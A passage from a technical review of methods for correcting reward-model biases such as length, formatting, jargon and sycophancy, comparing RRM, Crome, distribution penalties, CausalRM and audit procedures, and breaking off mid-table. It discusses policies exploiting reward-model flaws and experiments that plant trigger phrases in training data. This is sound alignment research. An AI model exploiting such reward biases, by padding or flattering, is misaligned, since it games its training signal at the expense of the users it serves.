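Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler method failed. When they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain states from every internal state at the chosen layers, average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But this method also subtracts that difference from the states of plain answers, which can push them well outside the normal range. Fein and colleagues deleted only the component that each state already had, at the last layer, and kept nearly all of the model's accuracy without a sparse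 autoencoder.

The choice of features also depends on the reward model. When Sun and colleagues applied the Skywork model's ten features to Tulu, another reward model with the same base, Tulu's accuracy where style favoured the correct answer fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. With Tulu's own ten features, it fell only to 86.4%. Skywork's features may carry information that Tulu uses to score clarity or structure.

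### Training against several features

Bharadwaj and colleagues change the training data instead. They start with comparisons in which neither answer has a given feature, ask GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and keep the original label. They then fine-tune the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also include some natural examples.

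They first did this separately for each of five features, then pooled the pairs for the three features where it had worked best. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over four reward models, with 95% intervals for the separate training.

| Feature | Skew, trained separately | Skew, trained together | Miscalibration, trained separately | Miscalibration, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
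| Length | −15.2 | −14.9 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | About −24 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | About −22 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −17.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 | Not included | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | Not included |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | Not included | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | Not included |

Joint training kept most of the benefit and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. The effects on jargon and vagueness were somewhat weaker, but the joint training set also had fewer examples of each feature, with 500 for vagueness instead of 1,000. Having fewer examples could explain the difference without any interference between features, and so could chance, since the intervals are wide.

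The rise in miscalibration for structure and sycophancy may also be due to chance, but the method makes overcorrection likely. In the generated pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so training can push the model past neutrality to penalising the feature. Before the correction, the models favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often, so any further reduction moved them away from human preferences. The joint correction pooled only the other three features, which left out the cases where it would have been hardest.

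Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report how training against one feature affected the others. The effect could be considerable, because their rewrites change more than one feature. A rewrite that lengthens an answer can also add jargon, as in their example about exercise, so training on the length pairs may also teach the model to avoid jargon.

### Reweighting the original data

*Patterning in Practice* reweights the training data to reach a result defined on a benchmark, RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model that still fitted the training data. For each training pair, they checked whether its loss rose and fell with the loss on each part of RM-Bench across these copies. If it did, giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that part. This expected response is called the pair's susceptibility. They then computed the smallest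 change in the pairs' weights that should improve accuracy where style favours the incorrect answer and reduce it where style favours the correct one, and retrained the model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method made no real correction for formatting apart from length, even though RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown. Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer tended to get less weight (a correlation of −0.228 with the difference in words). The correlation for numbered lists was −0.075, and it shrank to −0.006 among pairs of nearly equal length. Length doesn't fully explain the results, though, because reweighting the pairs by length alone overcorrected and lowered scores on RewardBench 2 much more.

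The main side effect was the earlier 44-point fall on harmless safety prompts. Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One restored the normal weight of the 2,112 comparisons between a long, helpful answer and a short refusal. The other set separate targets for each of five kinds of prompt, which made fifteen targets instead of three. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

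| Measure | Three targets | Three targets, refusal pairs restored | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, style favours the incorrect answer | +14.2 | +14.6 | +10.2 |
| Harmless safety prompts, style favours the correct answer | −44.1 | −13.3 | −1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

Setting fifteen targets nearly eliminated the loss on safety prompts, but accuracy fell further on RewardBench 2, which was not among the targets. This may be because the finer targets required a larger change to the data. The method reverses the label of any pair whose weight becomes negative, which happened to 18.1% of pairs with fifteen targets and 5.3% with three. Restoring the refusal pairs was a smaller change that removed about two thirds of the safety loss without lowering accuracy further on either benchmark, but the researchers first had to find out which comparisons had caused the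 problem.

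## Can causal methods remove biases that nobody has named?

Causal methods can partly remove a reward model's biases without a developer naming them, but most of these methods need other information instead, such as a description of what makes an answer good. They are appealing because developers can't anticipate every bias. For example, nobody would have thought to correct for a preference for three spaces between words before an automated search found it.

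### A graph and a definition

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a graph that divides an answer's attributes into two sets. Quality attributes, such as accuracy and relevance to the prompt, have arrows to the true reward, while superficial attributes, such as length and formatting, do not. A trained reward model's scores may still depend on the superficial attributes.

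Counterfactual invariance is the property that a reward model would have without those extra arrows. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, take the definition from earlier work by Veitch and colleagues. A reward r is invariant to a feature Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. The correct answer about autumn leaves should get the same reward in 30 words as in 60, provided that the extra words add nothing. (Shinoda and colleagues based their neuron edits on a similar counterfactual question, but for five named features.)

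Exact invariance to length would also remove every interaction between length and another feature. If length never changes the reward, it adds nothing to either plain or bold answers, so I = 0. Approximate invariance can leave interactions in place. For example, a reward model could add 0.5 units for length in plain answers and subtract 0.5 in bold ones. If half the answers are bold, the average effect of length is zero, but I = −1.

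### Swapping answers between prompts

One way to separate quality from surface features is to pair an answer with the wrong prompt. An answer about autumn leaves doesn't help someone who wants a pasta recipe, however well formatted it is. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, uses this idea to create extra training data. Its causal graph separates a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the answers, from artefacts, which depend only on the answers.

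For each comparison in the data, the method draws two others at random. It keeps the first prompt and all six answers, two of which address that prompt. The six answers form 15 pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight pair an on-topic answer with an off-topic one. The on-topic answer wins, even if people rejected it in the original comparison.
- Six pair two off-topic answers and count as ties.

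The eight mixed pairs balance every artefact, including those nobody has named. Suppose 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected answers contain bold text. Preferred and rejected answers appear equally often among the winners and the losers of the mixed pairs, so on average 20% of each side contains bold text. The same is true of any other property of the answer alone, including a combination such as "long and bold". In principle, the recipe therefore covers the joint effects of several biases as well as their individual effects.

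Liu and colleagues applied this to 700,000 comparisons. They kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was too unsure about, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Then they used DPO to train policies on the labels from each reward model. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length (characters) |
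|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without the ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

RRM shortened the answers by 29% and raised both win rates, although nothing in the recipe mentions length. The ties contributed almost nothing, so the mixed pairs probably did most of the work. (ODIN did much better here than in the reproduction by Kim and colleagues, though its ordinary win rate still fell.)

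In a second test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred training answers. Best-of-n selection then chose answers with this phrase less often with RRM than with an ordinary reward model. The main experiments measured no other artefacts, so they don't show whether bold text or a confident tone became more or less common.

The definition of an artefact also leaves out some biases. Agreement with a mistaken user depends on what the user said, so it counts as contextual signal, and swapping prompts does not reveal it as a bias. Conversely, some real quality is visible without the prompt. A reader can spot an arithmetic error in a solution without seeing the question, but when a correct and an incorrect solution are both paired with a different question, the recipe labels them a tie.

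This may be why accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, while the average over all parts rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why reasoning accuracy did not rise, but not why it fell.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues, describes a newer method that also relies on the prompt. It trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the answer, and uses the decoder's error to regularise the reward model. An answer that agrees with a user's false claim may still reveal the prompt's intent well, so this method too could fail to penalise such agreement.

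### Varying the quality instead of the style

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, needs a list of quality attributes instead of a list of biases. It builds its training data in four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a good answer, such as accuracy or clarity.
2. The language model rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. It makes a good answer worse or a weak answer better, and the better version wins.
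3. The method pairs both the original and the rewritten answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with a winner plus the tie-training loss on ties, weighted equally.

In both Crome and RRM, a reward model can satisfy all the off-topic ties and still prefer longer on-topic answers. For example, it could give 0 to every off-topic answer, 5 to a short on-topic answer and 6 to an equally good long one. These scores also rank every on-topic answer above every off-topic one. A reward model could plausibly learn such a rule. Many tied answers also differ in accuracy, so the model has to learn that accuracy affects the score only when the answer is on topic, and it could learn the same about length.

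The researchers also tried ties without this loophole. They rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but not its style, and labelled the two a tie under the original question. Training with these ties did best on reWordBench, a benchmark of changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, stray punctuation and irrelevant text. Training with the off-topic ties did best on RewardBench. Both versions beat training without ties.

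None of the 23 changes in reWordBench appeared in Crome's training data, so the benchmark is a fair test of biases that nobody named. The table shows average accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, with Gemma-3-27B-IT as the rewriter. The last column is the difference as a share of the RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 26% |
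| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 22% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20% |

Both methods therefore help with unlisted features, but changes that should make no difference still reduce Crome's accuracy by a fifth. Crome beats RRM on reWordBench mostly because it is more accurate in general. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench and beat the other models on 21 of the 23 changes.

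### Do the rewrites change only one attribute?

They don't, and the researchers acknowledge this. More complete answers are usually longer, so the preferred version in each rewritten pair is usually the longer one. Training on these pairs could therefore teach the reward model the length bias that the method is meant to remove. The off-topic ties are supposed to counteract this, but they have the loophole described above.

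Some side effects of rewriting should cancel out. A rewriter's habits, such as correcting typing errors, show up in the winning answer when the rewrite improves the original and in the losing answer when it makes the original worse. If the data contains equal numbers of both kinds of rewrite, these habits don't predict which answer wins.

The theoretical case for Crome assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one quality attribute, and that changing quality never changes a superficial attribute. The second assumption excludes the problem case, in which making an answer more complete also makes it longer. Under these idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of superficial attributes. With five quality attributes, going from 100 superficial attributes to 10,000 would require only about twice as many training examples.

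Crome also relies on a language model to determine what counts as quality. The abstract of the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the attributes as causally relevant "or the oracle deems to be", where the oracle is the language model. If the language model listed a validating tone as part of a good answer, Crome would train the reward model to favour flattery. This is a real risk because the language-model judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues strongly favoured validation.

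### Matching the rewards of long and short answers

Wang and colleagues take a more direct route but need a named feature. For length, they sort the answers into bins and add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the penalty compares the spread and shape of the rewards as well as their averages.

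The unconditional version of the penalty compares all long answers with all short ones. The conditional version compares long and short answers separately among the preferred answers and among the rejected ones. This distinction matters when length is partly informative about quality. Suppose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, and a perfect reward model gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones. Long answers then average 0.6 and short ones 0.4, so the unconditional version would penalise the model. If people always prefer the good answers, the conditional version would not, because preferred answers get 1 and rejected ones get 0 at every length.

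Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of bias in separate experiments:

- For sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of most of the correct training answers. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of the test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this share to 63%, and the conditional one to 20%.
- For length, both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than a simple length penalty.
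- For topics in film reviews, such as music or acting, the conditional penalty cut the average size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional penalty cut the bias only to 11.7 but raised accuracy to 88%.
- For demographic terms, the unconditional penalty roughly halved the overall discrimination score, from 0.121 to 0.058.

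In the length experiment, the reward model also ranked shorter answers higher when the penalty was stronger. Wang and colleagues count this as a reduction in length bias, but it could be the start of an overcorrection. Comparing the model's rankings with human choices on the same answers would help to distinguish the two.

### What a distribution penalty can miss

Equal distributions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, as Wang and colleagues point out. The difference matters most when biases interact. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of an answer:

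| | Plain | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1 |
| Long | 1 | 0 |

If half of the short answers and half of the long answers are bold, rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common among short and long answers. The penalty for length is therefore zero, and so is the penalty for bold text, by the same reasoning. But the reward depends entirely on these two features, with I = −2. A developer who named both biases and penalised each one separately would find nothing wrong.

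Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme, but any part of the reward that follows the same pattern would be missed in the same way. To catch it, the developer has to compare all four groups with one another. The number of comparisons grows quickly with more groups. Ten bins for length give 45 pairs, while combining them with ten bins for formatting gives 100 groups and 4,950 pairs.

### Splitting the internal representation

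Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming anything. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits the language model's final internal state into a causal part with 128 numbers and a non-causal part with 512. Only the causal part feeds into the reward. The training loss combines several terms:

- The Bradley-Terry loss makes the causal part predict people's choices.
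- A reconstruction loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original state.
- Two KL terms, one for each part, limit how much information that part can carry.
- An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training adjusts the split to make the adversary fail.

These terms don't clearly favour the right split. If length helps to predict people's choices, the Bradley-Terry loss favours keeping it in the causal part. The adversary favours removing it from the non-causal part, because it would predict those choices there too. The reconstruction loss requires one of the parts to keep the information, which leaves only the causal part. By this reasoning, the method should remove features that don't predict the labels and keep biases that do.

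Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, so it strongly predicted which answer was preferred. They then tested the reward models on answers where the phrase was equally common on both sides. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model but only 1.7 points, to 70.6%, for CausalRM.

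When the researchers removed one component at a time, performance fell by 3.3 points without the adversary and by 24.6 points without either KL term, so the limits on information seem to matter most. It is still unclear why these limits would make the model discard such a simple and predictive cue.

CausalRM also compared well with ODIN and the distribution penalty, which, unlike CausalRM, target length explicitly. Yang and colleagues grouped answers to mathematics problems by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the distribution penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. But length effects of opposite sign could cancel within a group, so a flat average does not rule them out. The distribution penalty has the same limitation.

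Limiting information can also cause trouble if the representation has only one part. InfoRM, one of the baselines, is an earlier method of this kind. When a policy was trained with it on mathematics, accuracy on the standard tests fell from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 48.0% at the end. Yang and colleagues found that the policy often cut its solutions short and left out the final answer in the required format. InfoRM and the other baselines favoured shorter solutions, which they consider a plausible contributor.

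### A comparison without a causal graph

Duan and colleagues' Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) uses neither named biases nor a causal graph. Its reward is a weighted sum of non-negative factors, with the same weights for every answer, and training pushes most of these weights towards zero. This discourages the model from relying on many weak cues, but it doesn't penalize a strong cue for being spurious.

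Duan and colleagues tested BNRM on the comparisons in RM-Bench where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The correlation between reward and length was 0.123 for BNRM, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. On its own, this looks like a substantial reduction in length bias.

Accuracy on the same benchmark, however, depended on style at least as much as before. It rose from 76.4% to 82.9% when style favoured the correct answer, but only from 33.6% to about 36% (calculated from the reported averages) when style favoured the incorrect one. The gap between the two conditions therefore widened from 43 points to about 47. One possible explanation is that the model relied less on length and more on formatting, but the results can't confirm this because RM-Bench varies the two together.

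A method therefore doesn't seem to need causal language to reduce a correlation with length. But RRM and Crome give a reason to expect spurious features, rather than useful ones, to lose weight, because their extra pairs contain information that the original comparisons lack.

### What the guarantees assume

Even unlimited ordinary preference data can fail to separate quality from bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that extra information can make this separation possible. Its results concern identifiability, which means whether unlimited data would determine the non-spurious factors behind a text. They show that the information in these factors can be recovered for the group as a whole, but they don't recover each factor separately.

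The first result requires a surrogate for the bias, such as measured length. It assumes that an invertible function turns hidden factors into text, so the text keeps all the information about them. It also assumes that the surrogate affects the spurious factors strongly enough to reveal them. Two values of the surrogate, such as "short" and "long", can be enough.

The guarantee covers only factors that are statistically independent of the surrogate. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness is statistically dependent on measured length, so it counts as spurious under the theorem. The method would then discard completeness along with padding.

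The second result needs no surrogate and so comes closest to removing biases that nobody has named. It uses several labellers, each of whom rewards a different set of factors. Suppose one person rewards accuracy and length, another accuracy and flattery, and a third accuracy and formatting. Only accuracy is common to all three, so keeping the shared factors removes three biases at once. The conditions are:

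- Every labeller cares about every real quality factor. If one of them ignores clarity, the method discards clarity.
- No spurious factor appeals to every labeller. If all of them like longer answers even slightly, length counts as quality.
- Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of the hidden factors, so the factors don't interact.
- The labellers' weights and the answers are varied enough to tell the factors apart.

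The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. Labellers differ in how much weight they give length, but the theorem requires at least one who gives it none. The third condition rules out the interactions that matter here, unless one of the hidden factors represents a combination such as "long and bold".

Ng and colleagues tested only the method that uses a surrogate, on one bias at a time. They planted "Yes, you are right." in the training data and varied how often it accompanied correct answers at test time. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the penalty from Wang and colleagues and 47% for an ordinary reward model. All three used representations from BERT, a small and old language model, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

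### When length carries real information

Ignoring length can make a reward model worse at recognising quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of an answer. The reward model gets an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of quality, so it attributes some of the effect of quality to length. The proposed remedy estimates and removes the effect of length, so someone has to name length as a bias first.

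Removing length from a reward model can make it less accurate. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.6, and the noise in the measurement of quality is as large as the variation in quality. The best linear reward model uses both inputs, and its score has a correlation of 0.78 with true quality. A model that uses only the quality measurement has a correlation of 0.71. If the candidates come from the same distribution, best-of-16 selection raises quality by 1.38 standard deviations with length and by 1.25 without it.

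But the first model also gives 0.37 units of reward for each standard deviation of pure padding. It is the better choice for light selection among ordinary answers but the worse one once a policy learns to pad. Whether a reward model should give weight to length therefore depends on how hard the policy will optimise, which a causal graph of the preference data does not include.

Crome handles this problem most naturally. A longer rewrite that adds a useful explanation still earns a higher reward, while labeling equally informative answers of different lengths as ties removes the credit for length that adds no information. RRM keeps the original comparisons, so it can retain some of the value of length, but it cannot separate explanation from padding.

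### Several biases at once

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply, and their tests cover few features.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Superficial features in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Answers to other prompts | Length, one opening phrase |
| Crome | A language model to list and edit quality attributes | 23 kinds of change, such as paraphrases and added text |
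| Distribution penalty | A value of the spurious feature for every answer | An opening phrase, length, review topics, demographic terms |
| CausalRM | Nothing beyond the comparisons | Length in mathematics, an opening phrase in dialogue |
| Ng and colleagues' method | A surrogate for the spurious feature | An opening phrase, review topics |
| BNRM | Nothing beyond the comparisons | Length and formatting, varied together |

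Only the distribution penalty and the tested version of Ng and colleagues' method require a named bias. Crome has the best evidence of working on unnamed biases, because reWordBench includes many changes that Crome's training data did not target. CausalRM and BNRM also work without a list of biases, but the evidence for each covers only two familiar features.

None of these experiments measures the interaction term I. Most of them test one feature at a time, and BNRM's test of length and formatting together doesn't separate their effects. The experiments show lower reliance on individual features, but the joint effect could still be large. Suppose a reward model scores a plain answer at 0, a version that is only long or only bold at 1, and a version that is both at 2. After a correction, those scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.8. Tests that add one feature to the plain answer would show that each bias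 had fallen by 90%, but adding both features would still raise the score by 0.8, and I would have risen from 0 to 0.6.

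## How can one tell whether a bias was removed or only moved?

The most direct test is to optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare what the two policies write. Scoring a fixed set of answers is not enough, even if the set includes all four versions of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove a theorem for each half of this claim.

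### Four starting policies and one audit

The first theorem covers any score that depends only on an audit distribution. It applies even if the evaluator knows each audit answer's original reward, corrected reward, listed features and true reward, although real benchmarks don't have the true reward. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, accuracy broken down by style, regression coefficients and any combination of these.

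The proof is an example in the linear-Gaussian model from earlier. The learned reward is f1 + f2 + f3, only f3 is real quality, and the developer subtracts f1. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit answers. The developer then uses the same two reward models, original and corrected, with four starting policies that differ only in how f1 correlates with the other features. The table gives the averages for β = 4. (Policy C needs a small positive correlation between f1 and quality, here 0.2.)

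| Starting policy | Correlation of f1 with f2 | Correlation of f1 with quality | Average f2 | Average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.25 | Successful removal |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.25 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.375 → 0.25 | Overcorrection |

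The audit scores are the same in all four rows because the rows use the same reward models and audit answers. Adding a sycophancy test or ten thousand more answers to the audit would not help, because the audit would still not show how the features correlate in the policy's own answers.

This proves that audit scores can fail, not that they usually do. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the optimised policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, though the policies differed by only 1.2 points in single runs. Audit scores therefore seem useful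 but unreliable for judging which reward model is better. Neither experiment tested whether audit scores can show that a correction worked.

Scores based only on rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the reward, even if the starting policy is fixed. With policy D, for example, halving the uncorrected reward would leave every ranking unchanged but lower average quality from 0.375 to 0.19.

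### When the audit answers come from the starting policy

The proof requires the audit answers to come from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. The theorem no longer applies if a developer samples them from the starting policy and knows β. The closed form gives the optimised policy's probabilities, so the developer can weight each answer by e^(reward / β), rescale the weights to sum to one within each prompt, and take weighted averages of quality and of every feature. Comparing these averages under both rewards estimates the effect of the correction without any training.

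The estimate is only reliable when optimisation is mild. In the linear-Gaussian model, n weighted answers give about as much information as n × e^(−2 × KL) unweighted ones, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. The effective sample is 78% of the original at a divergence of 0.125, 14% at 1, and about one answer in 22,000 at 5, where almost all the weight falls on a few answers. The sample may also contain no examples of what the policy would write after heavy training.

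### What is enough to tell the outcomes apart

The second theorem states that an evaluator can identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature under the two optimised policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in these averages. The theorem is therefore not surprising, but it is useful for specifying what tests should measure.

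It makes several assumptions:

- Rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's answers. (To satisfy this, the proofs cut off the normal distributions at a large value.)
- No listed feature duplicates a combination of the others, and each can vary while the others stay fixed. Counts of exclamation marks violate the second part in very short answers.
- The evaluator knows the true reward and which features are spurious.

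The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Someone has to choose the features and find a stand-in for true quality, and the conclusion is no more reliable than those choices.

Lamparth and colleagues state the theorem for fully optimised policies, but the comparison needs only the two policies' answers. It therefore also works for DPO, including versions that put a length penalty in the training loss and have no separate reward model to correct.

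### A correction that passed its own test

The local-regression length correction used as a baseline in earlier experiments shows how an audit can mislead. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fit a single curve of reward against length to the answers to all prompts. They assume that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones, so they treat the whole curve as bias and subtract it. The method needs no training and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers.

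In their own tests across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, and accuracy rose by 3.11 points. DPO with the corrected rewards also raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 10 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the correction on five reward models. They drew 64 answers to each prompt from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fitted the curve on some prompts and tested it on others. By one measure, the correction nearly removed the length bias on AlpacaEval prompts. The absolute correlation between reward and length over all answers pooled, averaged over the five models, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

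However, best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts, before and after the correction. The win rate is length-controlled and compares the answers chosen with and without the correction, so 50% means no change. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems used in the earlier length test.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, correlation within prompts | AlpacaEval, win rate | GSM8K, correlation within prompts | GSM8K, accuracy |
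|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

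After the correction, the correlation on AlpacaEval was negative in all four recent reward models, although the AllenAI model's was already negative. On GSM8K, it was positive in all five models. The four recent models had almost no length preference within mathematics problems before the correction (an average absolute correlation of 0.02) and a clear one afterwards (0.12).

### How pooled and within-prompt correlations can disagree

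A pooled correlation mixes comparisons between answers to the same prompt with comparisons between answers to different prompts. Suppose a one-fact question and a request for a tutorial each have two answers. The reward model scores the longer answer in each pair 0.2 higher, and it scores both tutorial answers much higher than the answers to the question. A straight line fitted to reward against length for all four answers has a slope of 0.84 units per 100 words. The last column shows the rewards after subtracting this line.

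| Prompt | Words | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| One-fact question | 200 | 1.2 | −0.48 |
| Tutorial | 300 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Tutorial | 400 | 3.2 | −0.16 |

The pooled correlation falls from 0.93 to zero. But the longer answer to each prompt, which used to score 0.2 higher, now scores 0.64 lower. Most of the slope came from the gap between the two prompts. That gap does not affect which answer best-of-n selection chooses or which policy reinforcement learning produces, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither.

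The right correction here subtracts 0.2 per 100 words, which makes the two answers to each prompt score the same. It would leave the pooled correlation at 0.89, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would reject it and keep the one that reverses the bias. To avoid this, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting each prompt's average reward and average feature values before estimating the bias.

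The same arithmetic may explain why the sign differed on GSM8K. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and a small language model gets harder problems wrong more often, so longer solutions would tend to have lower rewards when all problems are pooled. The correction would then add reward for length, even within a problem where the reward model had no length preference.

Answer quality changed less than the correlations did. The largest loss was 3.6 points of accuracy for the AllenAI model on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, two models did slightly worse and two slightly better, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved the most even though it had the strongest new preference for short answers. The re-test therefore shows that the pooled correlation is a poor measure of success, but not that the correction usually makes the chosen answers worse. Huang and colleagues may have gotten better results partly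 because many of the older reward models had a strong length bias to remove.

A within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better answers either. The re-test included the deletion of the length direction by Fein and colleagues, who estimate that direction from answers to the same question. It moved the AlpacaEval correlation towards zero in all five models and raised the win rate in four. In the AllenAI model, the correlation went from −0.061 to −0.011, but the win rate was only 46.2%, worse than with the length calibration. (Lamparth and Fein are authors of both papers, so an independent comparison of the two corrections would be useful.)

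### What 30 studies left unmeasured

In their survey of 30 studies, Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether each one reported enough to show that a bias was really removed. None did, but the gaps differ:

- Thirteen studies did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of an optimised policy's answers. Some trained no policy at all. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) did use best-of-n selection and found that their correction reduced sycophancy, but they did not measure whether the selected answers were any good.
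- The twelve studies with better answers and no reported loss did not track a stated set of untargeted features.
- Five studies had evidence of worse answers in at least one setting. They did not track untargeted features either, so the loss could be overcorrection or harmful substitution. For two of the five, the evidence comes from the re-test above and not from the original papers.

The study on Crome tracked refusals. When Crome was used for best-of-n selection, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected reward model at every n.

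None of the 30 studies provided the required evidence, partly because Lamparth and colleagues proposed that standard in the same paper that assessed them. Most of the studies set out to answer a narrower question, so the missing evidence does not show that their corrections failed. The paper's own experiment with a length penalty also only partly meets the standard, because it used one starting policy and one reward model.

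### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer wants to know how a new length correction affects other biases. The following plan draws on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues and on the problems described in earlier sections.

1. Choose the features and the acceptable changes in advance. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, refusals and invented details are sensible additions, and praise should be separate from agreement because the two can move in opposite directions.
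2. Fit the correction to differences between answers to the same prompt. Repeat the fit on answers from a second source to see whether the correction changes.
3. Take two starting policies from different model families and draw 64 answers from each to the same 500 prompts. Let the original and corrected reward models each choose the best answer to every prompt.
4. Judge the chosen answers without using the reward model or a judge built to the same specification. Questions with known answers and blind human comparisons are both suitable. One quality measure is not enough, since MMLU alone would have missed the fall in TriviaQA accuracy under the length penalty.
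5. Repeat the selection with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.
6. Train both policies briefly with the settings planned for the real run, using several random seeds. Record the standard deviation of the reward on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction, and repeat the training with the corrected reward rescaled to its original spread.

The first five steps take fairly little work. They need 64,000 candidate answers, which can be reused for every correction strength, and people or programs have to judge at most 5,000 selected answers. The sixth step takes much more work, but it is necessary because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can move an untargeted feature in opposite directions.

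Suppose the full correction gives these invented results under best-of-64 selection, with enough data to make sampling error negligible.

| Measure | Acceptable change | Policy A | Policy B |
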